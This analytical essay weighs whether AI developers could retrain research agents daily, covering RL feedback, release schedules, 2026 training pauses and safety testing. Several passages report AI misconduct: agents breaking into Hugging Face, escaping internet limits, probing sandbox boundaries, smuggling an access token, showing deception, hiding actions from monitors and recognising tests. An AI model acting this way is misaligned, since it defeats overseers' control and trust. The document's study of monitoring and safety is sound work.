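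Patel's example is computer use. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website, yet models have improved at this more slowly than at coding. He gives several possible reasons, including a shortage of good visual training data, but he thinks people underrate the difficulty of repeating the task. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a codebase, but it can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. It can build imitations of popular websites, but so far this has taken a lot of labor. Karpathy had described similar requirements in November 2025, writing that an agent can practise a task well if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward for each (quoted in Willison, 2025).

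Repeating a task makes a weak agent more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the agent has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72). Repetition also makes comparisons between attempts fairer, as in Cursor's simulated training, because every attempt is at the same task.

Speeding up training code meets both of Patel's conditions. The agent changes a copy of the code, and a program times a hundred training steps and checks whether the results still match the original's. A thousand agents can try this in parallel, and each attempt may take only minutes. Nightly updates could plausibly make agents much better at it.

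Choosing the next experiment is harder to practise. A good result doesn't prove that the agent chose well, because another experiment might have been more useful. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to save the state of the project and run several alternatives from that point. If it tries eight experiments, four times each because results vary, and each run takes four hours, evaluating one decision takes 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 hours of running time, on however many chips the experiment needs. This is practical for small models but not for runs that occupy ten thousand chips, and small experiments don't always predict large ones. Practising on past projects would take less computing, but their logs contain results only for the experiments that someone ran.

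Judging whether a research direction is promising meets neither condition. The answer may take a year, and by then the models, tools and competing ideas have changed, so nobody can try again from the same position. A good direction can also fail because the team carried it out badly. A company that finished 200 directions a year would need two years to collect the 400 outcomes required to detect a ten-point effect. Building a business, Patel's example of a skill that no simulator can teach, is hard to practise for the same reasons.

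### What 30,000 agents could learn in a day

A large developer can make up for some of the delay by running many agents at once. In August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each agent worked on one separate task after another, and their starting times were spread out evenly, the number of outcomes per day would be

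30,000 × 24 / (hours per task)

Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent averaged about 45 decisions an hour.

A pass-or-fail outcome carries at most one bit of information. The average amount depends on the chance of success p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result gives one bit of information on average if half of the attempts succeed, 0.47 bits if 90% do and only 0.08 bits if 99% do. An agent therefore learns little from tasks that it nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

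| Length of each task | Outcomes per day | Most information from pass-or-fail grades | Decisions per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720,000 | 90 kilobytes | 45 |
| 8 hours | 90,000 | 11 kilobytes | 360 |
| 48 hours | 15,000 | 1.9 kilobytes | 2,150 |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 0.1 kilobytes | 32,000 |

A day's grades from 48-hour tasks would fit on a page of text. That can still be useful for training a model with hundreds of billions of weights, because the reward only has to select among things the model can already do. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 possible habits. By the earlier formula, 15,000 outcomes a day would be enough to detect a common habit's one-point effect in less than three days, and a ten-point effect with at most an hour's worth of outcomes. The number of finished tasks therefore doesn't rule out daily updates, even when each task takes two days.

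The calculation assumes that every task ends with a correct grade, which is too optimistic. It also treats the tasks as independent, but many agents may work on the same project or run into the same bug, and they would learn little more from a thousand failures with one cause than from a single failure. When people step in to help an agent, its success is partly due to them. Agents running longer experiments also compete for the same chips, so 30,000 agents could not all run large experiments at once.

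In other respects it is too pessimistic, because it covers only one platform and ignores everything except the final grade. A measured speed or error rate can give more than one bit of information, and an agent may be able to learn exactly what went wrong from the log of a failed run.

### Partial credit for unfinished programs

Developers can get more feedback from each attempt by rewarding partial progress. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 12 competitions from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. For each competition, the agent wrote a program that trained a model, and the result was scored on test data using the competition's own metric.

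With this score alone, a program that can't load its data gets the same result as one that does everything right but saves the answers in the wrong place. The researchers therefore had a separate, frozen copy of Qwen insert progress messages into the agent's code. A failed program got −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completed, such as loading the data or training the model. A working program got its real score, generally between −1 and 1, so a broken program normally scored much lower than a working one, even with partial credit. With partial credit, average scores rose faster and training runs less often failed to produce any valid program.

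Differences in running time can also distort training. If machines spend equal time on one-minute and one-hour programs, training receives sixty short results for every long one. In one competition, an agent trained without correcting for this settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods did better. When the researchers weighted each result by its running time, the agent found slower, more accurate methods, though the average running time of its programs still tended to fall.

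Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead aim for the highest reward per unit of time. They estimate the long-run reward per hour, r̄, and charge each action for the time Δt it takes:

adjusted reward = R − r̄ Δt

Suppose agents average a reward of 0.5 per hour. A one-hour experiment worth 1 has an adjusted reward of 0.5 (1 − 0.5). A four-hour experiment worth 3 has an adjusted reward of 1 (3 − 4 × 0.5), so it justifies the extra time, but one worth 2 would not. This adjustment helps an agent use its chips well, but someone still has to know what each experiment was worth.

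After training, the best of 128 programs from the small Qwen model beat Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with fixed weights, by an average of 22%. This is direct evidence that weight updates from machine-learning work can make up for a large difference in model size. But Yang and colleagues chose competitions in which the untrained Qwen could already write a valid program within 128 attempts. They trained Qwen separately for each competition, which generally took one to three days on eight chips, and left transfer to new tasks for later research. The agent also wrote each program in one go, so they did not have to assign credit across thousands of steps.

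### Replicating papers with a model as judge

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to research. Its agent, a model with 106 billion weights, reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce it without access to the official code. An automatic system produces thousands of these tasks from papers at three leading conferences. For each paper, an agent reads the text and the official code and writes a detailed marking scheme, which another model uses to grade the attempts. This gives a score for a long piece of work without a human grader.

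A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, and Liu and colleagues considered RL on complete attempts infeasible. They first trained the model to copy sessions by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then applied RL with time limits of two, four and six hours. The judge graded whatever code the agent had written when time ran out. Sessions were too long for the model's context window, so they cut them into overlapping pieces, each starting with the paper. The table shows average scores on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers with marking schemes that the papers' authors wrote.

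| Stage of training | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| After copying Claude's sessions | 55.92 |
| After RL with a two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| After RL with a four-hour limit | 58.65 |
| After RL with a six-hour limit | 62.59 |

Copying added 17.3 points and RL added 6.7. The RL gain is more relevant to a leading developer, which may have no stronger model to copy. RL improved the agent even though every reward came from six hours of work or less, and the longest time limit brought the largest gain. The later versions had also received more training in total, so the longer limit may not be the only reason. Patel suspects that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, which would make a developer's longest projects the hardest to prepare an agent for.

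For training, Liu and colleagues also switched to a cheaper judge and automatically written marking schemes. They checked this combination by scoring three models with it and comparing the results with those from the original judge and human-written schemes. The models ranked in the same order, but the new scores were higher, at 14.6 instead of 13.2 for the weakest model and 60.7 instead of 52.3 for the strongest. The models' original scores were at least 16 points apart. RL needs a finer comparison, because it has to rank attempts by the same model, which may differ by only a few points.

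Random grading errors waste data but don't make training impossible. If a judge gives the wrong pass-or-fail grade 20% of the time, each outcome carries at most 1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits, so the 15,000 outcomes from two-day tasks carry at most about 4,200 bits instead of 15,000. Running more tasks can make up for this loss, but it can't correct a consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for longer reports.

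A judge can also compare a replication with the paper's official code and results, whereas original research has no such answer to compare with. Models have improved quickly where the answer exists. Anthropic says that on CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a paper's results using its code and data, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Some original problems also have a numerical score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project in which nine Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. A developer could use such a score as a reward, but someone has to find a problem where the score captures most of what matters.

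### Learning from written comments

Much of the feedback in research is text, such as an error log, a colleague's objection or a referee's report. On-policy self-distillation can use this text without converting it into a grade. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the lack of explicit reward functions as a reason for using this method.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the signal from distillation as dense, and a session of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 small corrections. In the talk *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, Hübotter (2026) presented the method as a way to learn from arbitrary real data rather than specially designed tasks. He also mentioned a tool he described as Claude Code with weight updates, which has more than 3,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The stars show that programmers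 are interested, but they are little evidence of how well the tool learns.

However, the 10,000 corrections all depend on the same log. If the log records that a run collapsed but not why, the teacher may infer the wrong cause, and training will then reinforce that error across the whole session. Extra corrections help the model learn an explanation, but they don't make it more reliable.

The method can also weaken skills that a research agent needs to find the cause itself. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way showed fewer signs of checking their work, going back to an earlier step or expressing doubt. Shorter answers didn't account for the difference. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review from August 2026, links this kind of collapse in mathematical reasoning to how training weights individual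 tokens, what extra information the teacher gets and how its guidance changes over time. Developers can adjust all three, so the damage may be avoidable.

### Turning failures into practice tasks

A developer could instead turn Monday's failure into a practice task. It would save the code and settings from just before the run, then shrink the experiment until the same collapse happened within ten minutes. Agents would have to find a change that let the run finish with a good result. In eight hours overnight, a thousand agents could make 48,000 attempts, each starting from the same point and checked automatically. A single failure would then give the agents many chances to learn which diagnostic steps help.

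Greenblatt expects developers to overcome poor sample efficiency partly by building many practice environments and spending a lot of compute where feedback is scarce. One update can benefit every copy of the model. Agents that write code well could also build most of the practice tasks, just as Patel expects them to build better imitations of websites.

Some failures are hard to reproduce in a small, short practice task. For example, a training run may become unstable only on thousands of chips, or after three weeks. Missed opportunities are even harder to turn into practice tasks. If an agent chooses a dull experiment over an important one, its log may still be full of successful steps, so the developer would have no crash to reproduce and might never learn what the other experiment would have found.

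Practice on checkable tasks might still improve judgement on tasks that can't be checked. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and the evidence for broad transfer is modest. After RL on replicating papers, the KLong model fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304, and completed 8 of 48 difficult terminal tasks, up from 7. It beat the median entrant in six of 22 Kaggle competitions, up from five, but lost the bronze medal it had previously won in one of them. All of these are engineering tasks with automatic scores. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether their agents became better at choosing what to investigate.

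## How often frontier developers update their models, and what interrupts training

OpenAI and Anthropic release a new version of their leading models about every two months. These periodic updates are roughly sixty times less frequent than the daily updates in Kokotajlo's forecast. Either company may update its internal research agents more often, but release dates are public, and the training interruptions of 2026 suggest what could delay a faster schedule.

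### Two months between versions

Counting every new model name makes updates look more frequent than they are. Anthropic released 15 Claude models between 29 September 2025 and 9 November 2026, an average of one every 29 days. But these models belong to four product lines with different prices and abilities. A new version of Haiku, the small and cheap line, doesn't help a research team that uses Opus. Someone who stayed with Opus got a new version every 60 days on average. Since October 2026, Anthropic's API has reported which line each model belongs to, listing both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as "opus".

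The table groups releases in the same way. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and, for Fable 5.2, its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the dates of GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates of OpenAI's autumn releases come from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) and endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks software versions.

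| Line | Versions and release dates | Days between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5 (24 Nov 2025), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 (29 Sep 2025), 4.6 (17 Feb 2026), 5 (30 Jun), 5.5 (28 Sep) | 141, 133, 90 |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5 (15 Oct 2025), 5.5 (7 Oct 2026) | 357 |
| Claude Fable | 5 (9 Jun 2026), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 84, 69 |
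| OpenAI's main models to July 2026 | GPT-5 (Aug 2025), 5.1 (Nov), 5.2 (Dec), 5.3-Codex (5 Feb 2026), 5.4 (5 Mar), 5.5 (23 Apr), 5.6 Sol (9 Jul) | About 3 months, 1 month and 2 months, then 28, 49, 77 |
| GPT Sol | 5.6 (9 Jul 2026), 6 (22 Sep), 6.1 (29 Sep), 6.2 (17 Nov) | 75, 7, 49 |
| GPT Astra | 6 (3 Sep 2026), 6.2 (17 Nov) | 75 |

OpenAI's model lines are harder to separate because it changed its naming. GPT-5.6 Sol was its flagship in July, but since September Astra has been the flagship and Sol a cheaper alternative. From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra, flagship releases were 28, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days apart, an average of 57. Google has released models less regularly. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and PYMNTS reported in October that Google had opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public.

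These intervals aren't shrinking toward a day. Sonnet's have become shorter, but OpenAI's grew during the first half of 2026, and Constellation Research said in September that the company was releasing models more slowly than its rivals. A 60-day interval would have to halve six times to reach one day. To do that in the roughly 400 days between late November 2026 and the end of 2027, it would have to halve every 67 days, which is longer than the current gap between two versions of Opus. If daily updating arrives by then, it will probably be a separate internal process rather than a faster release schedule.

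### What happens between two releases

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week apart, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI trained the second one in a week. A developer can work on several versions at once. Suppose that a version takes L days from its last training data to its release, and that a new one appears every d days. About L / d versions are then in progress at any time, and a lesson from work waits on average

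L + d / 2

days before it reaches users. GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of L. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and the first customers got the model on 3 September, 27 days later. With L = 27, a lesson waits 57 days if releases come every 60 days, and still waits 27.5 days if they come every day. Frequent releases help much less than one would expect unless the developer also shortens the checks before each one.

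Astra is an extreme case because OpenAI was adding safeguards against a new level of danger, and the model may have received more training during those 27 days. Internal agents may need fewer checks, but if those checks take five days, updating daily would still mean testing five candidate versions at once.

A release date can also be ambiguous. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol before its public launch and said it chose a "phased release" because benchmark thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model. Astra went first to customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's program for security work, and then to ChatGPT subscribers. The interval before such a release can differ by days or weeks, depending on which group's access one counts as the release.

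Some updates don't get a new name. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a fast model for ordinary conversation, in October 2025 to make it respond better to people in distress. It updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. GPT-5.3 Instant has an entry on 3 March and another update 13 days later, on 16 March. The later update improved its follow-up tone and reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". These adjustments are small, but they show that OpenAI can release a changed model to users within two weeks.

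Other changes don't alter the model's weights. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message. In the same weeks it adjusted how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering, accidentally lowered one setting and then restored it. Users would have noticed the models behaving differently on several dates, even though no new training had taken place. A release can also combine new weights with new software. 9to5Mac reported that Astra came with a new way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to keep notes when its context fills up, so part of any improvement programmers noticed may come from better memory.

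A version number also doesn't show whether the new model continues the old one's training. OpenAI could use the name GPT-5.5 for a further fine-tuned GPT-5.4 or for a new network trained from scratch. Developers occasionally give clues. Anthropic warns programmers that Haiku 5.5 splits text into more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did. The weights at a model's input and output are specific to one way of splitting text, so Haiku 5.5 is probably not just Haiku 4.5 with more training. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra builds on advances across pretraining, which suggests a new base model. Price is a poor guide, because it can change without any change in training. OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6 Sol and attributed this to more efficient serving.

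If a company replaces its base model every few months, it has to train each new model again on whatever its agents learned through nightly updates, as Mowshowitz objected. If it keeps extending one model, both the gains and any damage from those updates can accumulate.

Outsiders occasionally see two checkpoints of a model released under one name. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026, which a list of releases would show as a single entry. The reports show that Anthropic produced a second version worth testing within weeks. Two checkpoints can't establish a regular interval, though, and Anthropic may have made many more in between that no outsider tested.

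OpenAI has described a case closer to the 2027 forecast, in which it internally used an unreleased model that could work toward a goal for a long time. In one evaluation, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it invented a schedule for lowering the learning rate that improved the result considerably. Monday's agent does the same kind of AI research. But the model often looked for a way around the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached those limits.

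OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the incidents and later redeployed it. IT Brief UK reports that the company also changed the training, because the model remembered its instructions less reliably in long sessions. So OpenAI updated a research agent in response to how it behaved at work, and a list of release dates would not show this update. The updating was still periodic, people decided what to change, and the agent was out of service in the meantime.

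### What stopped in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next three months, OpenAI interrupted its training or its agents' work several times. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

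| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in OpenAI's research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July | OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately |
| RL training of OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Training resumed |
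| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | On hold on 18 August | OpenAI started it on 28 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| RL training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Both resumed, with internet access barred |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

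The September pause followed another escape, on 20 September, when a research model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. Last Week in AI reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run in under three hours. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's later statement that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

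OpenAI's most capable models weren't training during those 11 days, but the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, both of which it had presumably finished training before the pause. Someone who judged the company's training by its releases would have concluded that it was speeding up.

The two pauses in RL training lasted 25 days in total. On a two-month release schedule, a developer can make up much of such a delay by shortening other steps. A developer that updated its agents daily would lose 25 updates, but if nothing else stopped it that year, it would still make 340. Pauses of this length don't rule out daily updating by the end of 2027. They would matter more if they became longer or more frequent as models became more capable, and the incidents of 2026 are some evidence that they will.

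Stopping the agents would also disrupt continuous training, because a rolling update uses their work from the previous day. When OpenAI stopped frontier models from running code in its research clusters, it also cut off the logs that such an update would need. A company could continue to train on older logs and practice tasks, but the data would become more off-policy with every update. Training on customer use can be interrupted in the same way. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after its launch in June and restored it on 1 July. If it had been retraining Fable on customers' reactions, as Cursor does with Composer every five hours, it would have had no new reactions to train on for 19 days.

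OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for different reasons. Internal testers found more deception and a tendency to go ahead without asking permission, according to Last Week in AI's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Nothing had escaped, and the model worked. OpenAI released another Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the first. A developer that trains a new version every night would have to decide whether to shelve one far more often, but would lose only one day's training each time it did.

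The conditions for resuming may slow training more than the pauses did. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and evidence of good behavior throughout training, not just at the end. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. By the time it resumed in October, it had moved training and evaluation into offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A research agent can work offline if its papers, code and datasets are in the environment, but someone has to put them there and keep them current.

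Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of these environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and incorrect settings that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these within the 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

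### A test result describes one set of weights

Safety testing relies on a model's weights staying fixed between versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that if the weights keep changing, an evaluation has a "half-life". A finding that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, for example, becomes less reliable with every update.

The Initiative describes how this could happen without an attack or a mistake. Users sometimes argue when a model refuses a request, and most of those who do have a legitimate purpose. A model that learns from satisfied users will therefore learn to give in more often. It may become better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it. It may also learn to recognize tests by their formal style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere, in which case repeating the test won't help.

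The first problem also affects research agents. Last Week in AI describes an incident from May 2026 in which one of OpenAI's internal models had twice been told to work entirely locally on a mathematics problem. It smuggled out a private access token to look at another team's work. A nightly training process that scored the session only by its answer would have rewarded the theft. A developer therefore has to search each day's logs for such behavior between the end of the day's work and the start of the training update.

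Many techniques for evaluating and aligning models also assume a single static base model, as Stephanie Chan's talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out. One of them is RL from human or AI feedback, which usually comes near the end of training and gives the model much of its caution. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage". Safety training has the final influence on the model's behavior because no training follows it, and it loses that advantage if the model keeps learning from its work.

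The essay also suggests a way to keep the advantage under rolling updates. Each day, after training on the new logs, the developer could briefly train the model on its intended character before putting it back into service. This takes some computing and perhaps an hour or two, so it fits into a nightly schedule but not into strict online learning, which has no break between updates and work.

Another proposal, from the Oxford Initiative, is to measure how far a model has drifted from the version that passed the full tests, and to trigger a new evaluation when it has drifted too far. If the limit were fifty times the change that a typical night's training causes, full tests would be necessary only about every 50 nights, even if every night pushed the model in the same direction. That is close to how often developers release new versions today, so agents could improve every day while outside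 testers kept their usual schedule. Choosing the measure is difficult because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on one dangerous ability. The Initiative says that none of its proposals is fully developed. In January 2026 it also thought that continual learning at scale in frontier models, meaning models that change while people use them, was still "pretty far by AI timelines".

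### Testing every new version automatically

Developers can automate checks that would tire human reviewers. A company with thousands of tests can run them on every checkpoint, as Cursor does before it deploys a new version of Composer, and reject any version that performs worse. OpenAI also monitors its models during training. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

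These times suit a daily schedule well. The detectors must also work despite some change in the weights, since OpenAI requires them for all RL training with tools in models at least as capable as Sol, and RL changes the weights at every step. This is some evidence against the Oxford Initiative's concern that methods for inspecting a model's internals assume the model stays fixed. The evidence is limited because a detector could work well through one training run and gradually become less accurate over hundreds of updates.

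The number of updates creates a problem of its own. Suppose that 2% of new versions have a serious fault and that automatic tests catch 95% of these. One version in a thousand then gets through. With six releases a year, the chance of at least one bad release is 0.6%. With 365 updates, it is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

This overstates the difference, because a nightly update changes a model much less than two months of training does and so should be less likely to introduce a fault. If the risk were proportional to the amount of training, the total risk would be about the same on either schedule. But keeping it that low would require very good tests, since a fault that develops slowly may not be visible on any single night.

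False alarms are the more immediate obstacle. If a developer runs 20 independent tests each night and each wrongly reports a decline 1% of the time, there will be at least one false alarm on 18% of nights, or about 66 nights a year. Each time, someone has to investigate, or the system has to discard a night's training that was probably fine. The developer could reduce this to about one false alarm a month by cutting each test's false alarm rate to 0.17%, but the tests would then miss more of the small declines.

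Developers also can't write automatic tests for behavior that nobody has thought of. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Before July 2026, it monitored tool use in its riskiest work but not in all of its training, and it extended the coverage only after the Hugging Face incident. The internal model that kept trying to escape its sandbox would have passed tests designed for models that gave up. Such faults appear over long sessions in realistic environments. A test of a 48-hour task takes 48 hours however many chips are available, so a developer that updated its model daily would have to start using each new version before its longest tests had finished.

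Returning quickly to the old version makes this less dangerous. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of its responses. It withdrew that version less than a week later, after automatic monitoring detected that more of its output was being flagged. A faulty version used only inside a company would reach fewer people, but in a week research agents can do things that restoring the old weights won't undo, such as changing shared code or influencing which experiments get chips.

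Legal requirements add less delay than testing, at least for internal agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't define how much change is substantial. A developer that retrained a public model every night could argue that no single update qualified, even though after three months the model might be very different from the one described in its last report.

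But the law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party. Research agents used only inside the company don't require a new report, however often their weights change. The largest developers do have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company could update its agents about ninety times between summaries and still meet that requirement.
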